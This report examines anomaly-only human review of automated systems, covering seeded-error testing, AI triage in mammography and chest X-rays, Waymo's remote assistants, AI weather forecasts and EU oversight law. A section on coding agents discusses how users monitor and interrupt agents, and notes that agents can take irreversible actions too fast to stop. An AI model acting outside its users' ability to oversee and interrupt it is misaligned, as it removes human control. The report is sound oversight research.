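The average hit rate can mislead if the seeds are of different kinds. Suppose four fifths of them are knees and the rest are children's chests. A doctor who catches 95% of the knees and 20% of the children's chests has an overall hit rate of 80%. To know her hit rate on children's chests to within ten points, the hospital may need 96 seeds of that kind.

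Her false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because there are many normal images. If she flags 50 out of 1,000, the rate is 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The hospital should report it alongside her hit rate.

### What seeds can't measure

The measured hit rate will be too high if reviewers can recognise seeds. A seeded X-ray might have an old date or a patient number in the wrong format, or a doctor might remember it from last month. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeds. Developers can alter the AI's output, which gives them as many seeds as they want, but the errors may not look natural. They can also reuse real errors that people corrected in the past. These look natural, but there may not be many of them, and they are probably easier to spot than errors that nobody noticed.

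The hospital can check for this by occasionally asking doctors to mark the images they think are seeds. If they can pick out seeds whose images and outputs look ordinary, something else is giving the seeds away. The hospital can also compare hit rates on new and reused seeds, and retire the reused ones if doctors do much better on them.

Even perfectly disguised seeds test only for failures that someone has thought of. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, even though airports have used seeded threats for years. Reviewers who know which kinds of anomaly to expect may also do better on tests than in their normal work, where they can overlook things they have no reason to look for, as the radiologists overlooked the gorilla.

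The hospital could therefore ask someone outside the review team to design a few kinds of seed that the doctors haven't been told about, and report the results separately. If doctors catch 85% of the familiar kinds and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, 40% is the better guide to how they will handle something new. The hospital can use each kind this way only once, because the doctors will know about it afterwards. When a real anomaly of a new kind appears, the hospital should add it to the ordinary seeds and check whether the other doctors would have caught it.

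## How the reviewer's job has changed in medical imaging

In most hospitals a radiologist still reads every image, even if AI has read it too. But since 2021, some screening programmes and clinics have used AI to decide how many people look at an image, or whether anyone does. Radiology therefore has better evidence than most fields on what happens when reviewers stop checking every case.

### The argument for separate roles

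In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol published an editorial arguing that radiologists and AI should do separate jobs. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they think AI assistants have disappointed because radiologists don't know when to trust them, so they ignore some good advice and accept some bad advice. They also blame unclear procedures, worries about liability and payment rules that give hospitals little reason to use AI. They propose three ways to divide the work:

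- AI first: AI does the early part of the job, such as gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the image, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

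A hospital could switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre, for example, might use AI first overnight and doctor first while teaching trainees. Case allocation is the closest to anomaly-only review because radiologists never see some of the images. In one version, AI clears the normal images and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. The editorial makes its argument without reporting an experiment, and Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, speed and what happens to patients.

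The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that people and AI make partly different mistakes. This is one reason to expect separate roles to work, but it is also a reason to have a person look at every image. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. He wouldn't replace the radiologists, because they would find some of the 5% that the tool misses. They can do that only if they look at the scans that the tool marks as clear.

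Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) reports a proposal by Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals. Once regulators allow it, he would have AI read every image first and radiologists review only those that look abnormal. The physicians' union Doctors Council (2026) objected that AI should strengthen doctors' judgement, not replace it. The American College of Radiology and RSNA had already asked the US regulator to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal images. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, one of their reasons was that there were no agreed criteria for showing that such software works equally well at different hospitals.

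RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* covers a debate on the same question at the society's 2025 meeting. In an informal poll, 68.4% agreed with Warren Gefter that AI isn't accurate or reliable enough to read chest X-rays alone. The others agreed with Saurabh Jha, who thinks the job no longer requires a medical degree. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, estimates that 15 to 20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never happened. She also worries about rare and subtle findings, and about who is legally responsible for a missed finding. Her estimate applies to models that write whole reports. Software that only separates normal images from the rest has fewer chances to produce unsupported statements, but it can still miss a rare finding.

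### The Swedish mammography trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reader. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI.

In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the image without them.

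Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the early results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the results after two years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
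| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Finding more isn't always good, since some cancers would never have harmed the women who had them. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better measure of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

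This is strong evidence that a hospital can safely remove the second reader from most mammograms, but weaker evidence for removing the first. The radiologists were told to recall women with roughly the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. The trial had no AI-only group, so its results can't show how much the radiologists added.

An analysis of the first 80,000 women gives some idea of what a person on every image costs. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, break down the AI group by score:

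| AI score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, finding each cancer took about 100 hours of reading in the lowest-scoring group and about half an hour in the highest. If radiologists had skipped the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, reading would have fallen by about 80% instead of 44%, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers.

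*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that points to a similar trade-off. In its analysis of 30,724 stored scans, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Both figures leave out any cancers that the radiologists had also missed.

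In addition to the images, the Swedish radiologists had the women's own reports of symptoms, such as lumps. These symptoms were the reason for about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, compared with 3% among those with a score of 10. A lump is a good example of a broken leg because it can matter even when the mammogram looks normal. But a clinic doesn't need a radiologist to spot it, since women could report lumps on a form and software could send everyone who does to a doctor.

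### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, goes further than the Swedish trial. In March 2022 it received the European safety mark that lets it report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, it looks for 75 abnormalities, writes a report if it finds none and forwards the other images to a radiologist. Oxipit first runs it on X-rays that a clinic's radiologists have already read, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it work alone.

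AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes how ChestLink is used at a clinic in Kaunas that takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. The clinic uses it for preventive check-ups, for example of drivers and people going to work abroad, so most of those patients are presumably healthy. Oxipit said in 2022 that ChestLink could report on 26% of the clinic's X-rays. In a pilot at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, radiologists would still check ChestLink's reports, though Oxipit quotes a manager there who hopes to drop that check later.

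The validation data look good for ordinary patients. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* summarises a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays from primary care. The software forwarded 99.8% of the abnormal images and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. It therefore cleared about 1,700 images, about ten of which were abnormal. The company says none of the misses was critical. In Denmark, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. Plesner says in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* that they couldn't find an X-ray on which it had made a major mistake.

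The largest of these tests used a different product, Annalise CXR. For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (2026), Storey, Chung and colleagues ran it at five British hospital sites for a year without its results affecting anyone's care. It called 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the radiologists' reports disagreed with the software and found 31 clinically significant misses, which is 0.25% of the images it called normal, or one in 400. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% because they divide the misses by all the X-rays, including the 50,661 that a radiologist would still have read.

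Radiologists miss things too. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the reports radiologists had already signed and found 5,289 apparent discrepancies. An outside radiologist thought 47 were relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35. The original radiologists had therefore missed something relevant in at least 35 images, or about one in 700, but someone had to check about 150 flags to find each one.

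Autonomous reporting is now reaching mammography. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist's review. The certification allows hospitals in 32 countries to use the software this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

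### Risk and novelty

All these systems send people the images that are most likely to show disease. Anomaly-only review would also send them the images that are least like the training data. Write r(x) for the estimated risk of disease in image *x*, and n(x) for a detector's measure of how unfamiliar the image is. The Swedish trial and ChestLink use rules of the form

send *x* to a person if r(x) > t,

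whereas a rule that looks for novelty as well would be

send *x* to a person if r(x) > t or n(x) > u,

where *t* and *u* are thresholds. A large, typical tumour is high-risk but familiar. A healthy chest with a new kind of implant is unfamiliar but low-risk. The image to worry about shows a rare disease that the software scores as low-risk, because the first rule never sends it to anyone.

A strict risk threshold catches some of the same unusual images as a novelty detector. ChestLink clears only about a third of normal images, so an image probably has to look very ordinary before the software reports on it alone. Many rare diseases also cause common signs, such as fluid around the lungs, that will send the image to a radiologist. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging* says that the software works alone only when it is highly certain that there is nothing to find. But a network trained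 on chest X-rays can also give a high-certainty result for an X-ray of a knee, so a strict threshold may not catch every unusual image.

The validation studies are too small to show how the software handles rare diseases. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear about once in the Finnish study and six times in the British one. To find out, the developers would have to collect images of such diseases on purpose and count how many the software clears.

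Suppose 100 patients have a rare disease that the software didn't learn about, and that it gives all of them a low risk score. A radiologist recognises the disease 60% of the time, but only 50% of the time if she has seen the low score. A novelty detector flags 38% of these patients and 5% of ordinary ones, which is the earlier estimate for rare skin conditions. The designs then compare like this:

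| Who reads low-risk images | Patients found | Readings per 1,000 low-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 84 | 2,000 |
| One radiologist, then AI checks her report | 60 | 1,000 |
| One radiologist who sees the low score | 50 | 1,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A radiologist, for a random 5% | 3 | 50 |
| A radiologist, for images the detector flags | 23 | 50 |

The detector finds far more of these patients than a random sample of the same size would, but fewer than half as many as one radiologist who reads everything. The figures for radiologists may be too high, since the dermatologists in the skin competition recognised only about a quarter of the diseases the software hadn't been trained on. The figure of 84 is also based on the assumption that two radiologists make independent mistakes.

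The drop from 60 to 50 is a guess, but there is a reason to expect a drop. The Swedish researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to make them less inclined to recall women with low ones. That should reduce false alarms, but it also means that when a woman has an unusual cancer and a low score, the radiologist reading her scan expects to find nothing.

The Swedish trial doesn't show whether this happened. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, was the only common type found less often in the AI group (31 cases against 40), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues also mention an earlier study that didn't find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. Rare diseases hardly appear in the results. The researchers left out five women whose recall led to a lymphoma diagnosis, four of them in the AI group, because the trial was about breast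 cancer. That is reasonable, but an unexpected lymphoma is the kind of anomaly a reviewer should catch.

The trial sent a small number of images to people for a reason other than risk. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, so the usual two radiologists read them. Every system needs a rule like this, but it doesn't help with a strange image that the software processes normally.

### Designs in which people help the AI

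Instead of asking a person to correct the AI, a hospital can have the AI take the person's opinion into account. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested this with 11 radiologists. They looked at brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would light up if the patient had the dye. A model made the same predictions, then revised them after receiving each radiologist's answer and confidence. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on scans that would and wouldn't light up, was:

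| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist with the model's help | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model with the radiologist's help | 84.1% |

The radiologists' figures may be too high, because the other rates Ruffle and colleagues report for radiologists working alone imply about 66%. The model was clearly better either way. This fits the old advice from Dawes and colleagues to have people supply observations and let a formula weigh them. But the improvement from 82.4% to 84.1% could be due to chance, and the radiologists still had to look at every scan, so this design wouldn't save them time.

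AI-first designs don't necessarily save much time either. Aidoc's First Read, which is still investigational, drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to check. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a company study of more than 20,000 cases, in which independent radiologists judged reports without knowing which ones were written with the tool. In a separate study that Hong cites, radiologists accepted 64% of AI drafts without changes, but she thinks correcting a draft can take as much effort as writing a report.

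The designs also differ in how much they have been tested on patients whose care depended on them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found only three randomised or paired prospective trials of AI-supported mammogram reading, including MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer.

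| Design | Images that radiologists read | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One or two readers, depending on risk | All | Randomised trial (MASAI) |
| AI replaces one of two readers | All | Prospective trial with paired readings (ScreenTrustCAD) |
| Only high-risk mammograms go to a radiologist | About 30% | Stored scans |
| Annalise clears normal chest X-rays | About 80% | Silent trial |
| ChestLink clears normal chest X-rays | About 75 to 80% | Stored images, some clinical use |
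| Radiologist helps the model | All | Stored scans |

The evidence is strongest for designs that keep a radiologist on every image, and none of these designs sends an image to a person because the image is unfamiliar. The closest alternative is advice from Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine. She wants radiologists to know when each tool is unreliable, for example that it gets 30% of scans wrong if the patient moved. She would also track how often radiologists accept the tool's answers. If a tool is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 answers, the radiologist has accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

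A hospital could test novelty routing safely with another silent trial, in which a detector scores every image in the background while radiologists read them all as usual. Of the 12,422 X-rays that Annalise classified as normal, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would send about 620 to a radiologist. A random sample of that size would contain one or two of the 31 significant misses, so the detector would have to catch clearly more than that to be useful. It might not, because Storey and colleagues found that most of the misses were subtle or overlapping lesions, which are hard to see but not necessarily unfamiliar.

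## Review jobs in driving, forecasting and AI agents, and what the law asks

Radiology software doesn't yet send an image to a person because it looks unfamiliar. Driverless cars already do something similar, by contacting remote staff when they meet a situation they can't interpret with confidence. Weather forecasters and users of AI agents also leave most routine work to software, but they often have to notice problems themselves. The three jobs compare like this:

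| | Waymo's driverless cars | Weather forecasting | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the anomaly | The car's software | The forecaster | The user or the agent |
| What the person sees | One question about one car's surroundings | Several forecasts and recent observations | The agent's messages and actions |
| How long they have | Seconds | Hours or days | Seconds to minutes |
| What they may do | Answer or suggest a path, which the car can reject | Change the forecast | Stop the agent, correct it or take over |

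### Driverless cars that ask for help

Waymo's cars can send questions to remote assistants, on anything from whether the car is clean to how to get round an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), nobody monitors the cars for problems. Software passes each question to an available assistant with the right training, who usually answers within seconds and then waits for a question from another car. The car can reject the answer, and it usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives.

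In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars. The cars gave 400,000 rides a week. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports a fleet of 4,000 cars in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, Waymo would then need about 470 assistants on duty. It will probably need fewer, because the company says its cars send fewer help requests per mile as the software improves.

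For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their cars request help from remote assistants, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo argues that the number reveals little about how well its cars drive, since many requests turn out to need no answer. That may be true, but without the number nobody outside the company can tell whether its assistants are mostly idle or close to their limit.

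Other companies give their remote staff different powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its staff give advice but not drive, and designs its trucks to pull over safely if they get no answer. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Assistants who wait for questions avoid much of the strain of watching an uneventful road for hours, but they can still give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop signs out while it picked up children. The car sent an assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and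 the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.

The software had correctly detected the problem, stopped and sent a sensible question, but the human assistant made the result worse. Markey's office wonders whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an out-of-date picture because of a slow connection. A missing licence seems unlikely, since the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo says only its overseas staff may rely on foreign licences. The preliminary findings don't explain the mistake.

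A better procedure might have prevented it. Waiting behind a parked bus wastes a minute, while passing one that is picking up children could kill a child. So a car that detects a possible school bus stop shouldn't proceed on one assistant's "No" unless such answers are almost never wrong. It could ask a second assistant or wait until the stop signs fold away.

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Waymo's cars may have failed to do this when they drove into closed freeway lanes.

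### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new and hadn't yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

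Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, reports that some traffic lights failed as early as noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 pm the cars began sending questions much faster than usual. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and dark traffic lights caused others. In more than 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, which leaves about 60 in which someone had to move it. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency crews moved by hand. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that a company representative admitted to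 a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing at which officials watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stalled Waymo cars.

Some arithmetic shows how a team that is normally large enough can suddenly fall behind. Let *N* be the number of cars in the area, *d* the minutes each one drives between questions, *s* the number of assistants available and *t* the minutes an answer takes. When there are more questions than the assistants can handle, they give s/t answers a minute between them, so each car gets one every N·t/s minutes. It spends *d* of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

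W = N·t/s − d.

Waymo hasn't published the real values, so this example assumes 600 cars, 20 assistants and half a minute per answer. If each car normally asks one question an hour, about five assistants are busy at a time. If a power cut makes each car ask after every three minutes of driving, the average wait is 600 × 0.5 / 20 − 3, or 12 minutes. Doubling the number of assistants would still leave cars waiting four and a half minutes. If the cars asked once every 30 minutes of driving instead, the original 20 assistants could easily keep up.

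Waymo has taken the second approach. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer queries about dark traffic lights. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in these queries, which works much like a control chart. Someone could have acted even earlier, because the first lights had gone out five hours before the backlog began.

Any organisation that hands unusual cases to people could have the same problem, because a single change may make hundreds of cases unusual at once. If a new X-ray machine caused the software to hand back every image one morning, the doctors would face a long queue too. But an X-ray can usually wait an hour, and a car in the middle of a junction can't, so the car also needs a safe fallback if nobody answers.

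More assistants would be little help if a fault disabled a whole fleet. Gioino (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

California changed its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says they set licensing and training standards for remote staff. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, including how long they were there, whether they blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several got stuck together. But the rule applies only if a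 person has to collect the car or drive it away, so it would have missed over 96% of the long stops during the power cut, including stops where cars blocked a junction while waiting for an answer.

### Forecasters who supervise AI models

Weather forecasters have worked with computer forecasts for decades. The older programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from records of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

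A forecaster needs to know whether an AI model can predict a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. They tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

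The version trained without strong storms greatly underestimated their strength, even though it was about as accurate as the full version at predicting the world's weather in general. A forecaster who had used it every day for years would have had good reason to trust it and no warning that it would fail.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success with Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A hurricane that would break all local records may therefore be more familiar to an AI model than to the people who live there.

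This test used one model with data deliberately removed, and newer models may do better. But Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in models trained without such gaps. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European centre's physics-based model, which forecast record heat, cold and wind better at nearly every lead time. The AI models tended to underestimate record heat, and their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins.

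Forecasters therefore know roughly where to look and the likely direction of the error. Software could alert them when any forecast comes close to a local record, and show the AI and physics-based forecasts side by side. The forecaster would then use satellite images and recent measurements to decide which to believe. This is a more promising job than searching every forecast for something odd.

The best evidence on whether forecasters' changes help predates AI models. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) studied the US government's national forecasters. When predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, the forecasters did 20 to 40% better than two American models and 5 to 15% better than the European one. They also improved temperature forecasts, generally by a lot when they made changes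 of at least 8°F. Demand planners likewise tended to do better with large changes than small ones.

The forecasters' changes improved on a single raw model, but they didn't beat the best automated forecasts, which combined many model runs and corrected them for past errors. The same may be true of AI forecasts, so a weather service should compare its forecasters with the best automated forecast available. It can do this quickly because it usually learns within days whether each change helped.

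### Interrupting an AI agent

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes for many minutes without help. Its user can approve each action in advance, or let it work and interrupt if something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user, and experienced users stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

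Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that experienced users are more alert. They may also give the agent harder tasks. The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

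Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions. The most common reason (32%) was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some had nothing to do with errors, because users had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

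The study doesn't include a count of the errors users missed, because nobody checked the uninterrupted turns for mistakes. Suppose 60 of an experienced user's 1,000 turns contain a serious error. She interrupts about 90 turns, and in about 29 of those she supplies information or a correction. Even if all 29 involved a serious error, she would have missed the other 31, unless some of her other interruptions happened to stop them. Her employer could measure the share of errors she catches by planting known errors in the agent's work, as with seeded X-rays.

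The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). An agent that is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask, and a Waymo car's requests for help have the same weakness.

Interruptions can also come too late. An agent may delete a folder in less than a second, before anyone can read what it is about to do. In a separate sample from agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed impossible to undo. If that figure is about right, a user could insist on approving only those actions, about eight in every 1,000. The software would need fixed rules to recognise them, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge what it can undo.

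### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

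- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

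These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The law doesn't fit the three jobs above very well. Cars have their own safety rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. A weather model or coding agent is high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the purposes the Act covers.

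*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Act gives little guidance on how an organisation should arrange its oversight, and none on how long that oversight should last. A company could follow the Act closely and still give someone an eight-hour shift watching for faults that appear once a month.

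### Doubts about the overseer

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken. The paper doesn't interpret the law, but several of the EDPS's doubts matter for anomaly-only review.

Systems can't be relied on to hand unusual cases to people. Many can't assess the limits of their own abilities, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on. Explanations can't be relied on to help people notice exceptions either, because they mostly describe how a system makes ordinary decisions. A reviewer may read a sensible explanation and never learn that the case was unlike anything in the training data.

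A third assumption is that reviewers are free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different kinds of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had too many cases and little guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes, so an adviser who found a real anomaly might not have been able to act on it.

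The paper also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions alone where people rely heavily on its advice. That would prevent them from claiming that a decision was human because someone had clicked "accept".

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked overseers what would help them. They gave 12 people who had experience marking students' work 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless.

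Afterwards the participants preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking those with full marks or none, those unlike any other student's, and those where a few more points would let a student pass. They then designed their own software on paper. All four groups' designs sorted or filtered the answers so that overseers could find the important ones. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because these encourage people to mark everything again. The participants also wanted clearer responsibilities, information about where the AI was weak, work that seemed worthwhile and contact with other overseers. One group proposed a shared "Board of Shame" for the strangest answers, which could also serve as a register of anomalies.

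These ideas came from 12 people, and Faas and colleagues didn't test whether any of the designs help overseers find more errors, or whether the AI was worse at marking unusual answers. Without an "accept" button, the organisation also loses its record of which answers someone looked at. The software could instead record which ones a reviewer opened.

### Is looking only for anomalies enough?

Article 14 doesn't require a person to judge every output again, and its first requirement nearly describes anomaly-only review. But a reviewer must also be able to reject an output "in any particular situation". She can't do that if she can open only the cases a detector flags and the software acts on the others at once. She probably needs access to every case, enough time to intervene before serious harm occurs, and a way for staff or customers to bring a case to her. Anomaly-only review clearly fails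 the stricter rule for systems that identify people, which requires two people to confirm every match.

An organisation that had never measured how many anomalies its reviewers catch would also have trouble calling its oversight effective. The Act doesn't set a minimum hit rate, and courts haven't yet said what "effectively" requires. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the system than either person or system could alone. Anomaly-only review aims mainly at the first two. Gaube and colleagues also recommend separate compliance oversight, in which someone outside the daily work can, for example, order a hospital to have its system retrained.

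The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may be a bigger obstacle. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If a bank's reviewer sees only unusual loan applications, the software decides all the others alone. The bank must then rely on one of the law's exceptions, such as the customer's explicit consent, and let customers ask for a person to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that even calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

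A cautious bank could let the software approve ordinary applications, as New Zealand's accident insurer planned to do with claims, and have a person decide every likely refusal and every anomaly. That would be more work than reviewing anomalies alone. If the software would refuse 2,000 of 10,000 applications and a detector flags 5% of the 10,000 as unusual, a person reviewing only anomalies would read 500. Adding the refusals would bring the total to about 2,400. The reviewer would also have to judge the refusals properly, which anomaly-only review was meant to spare her.
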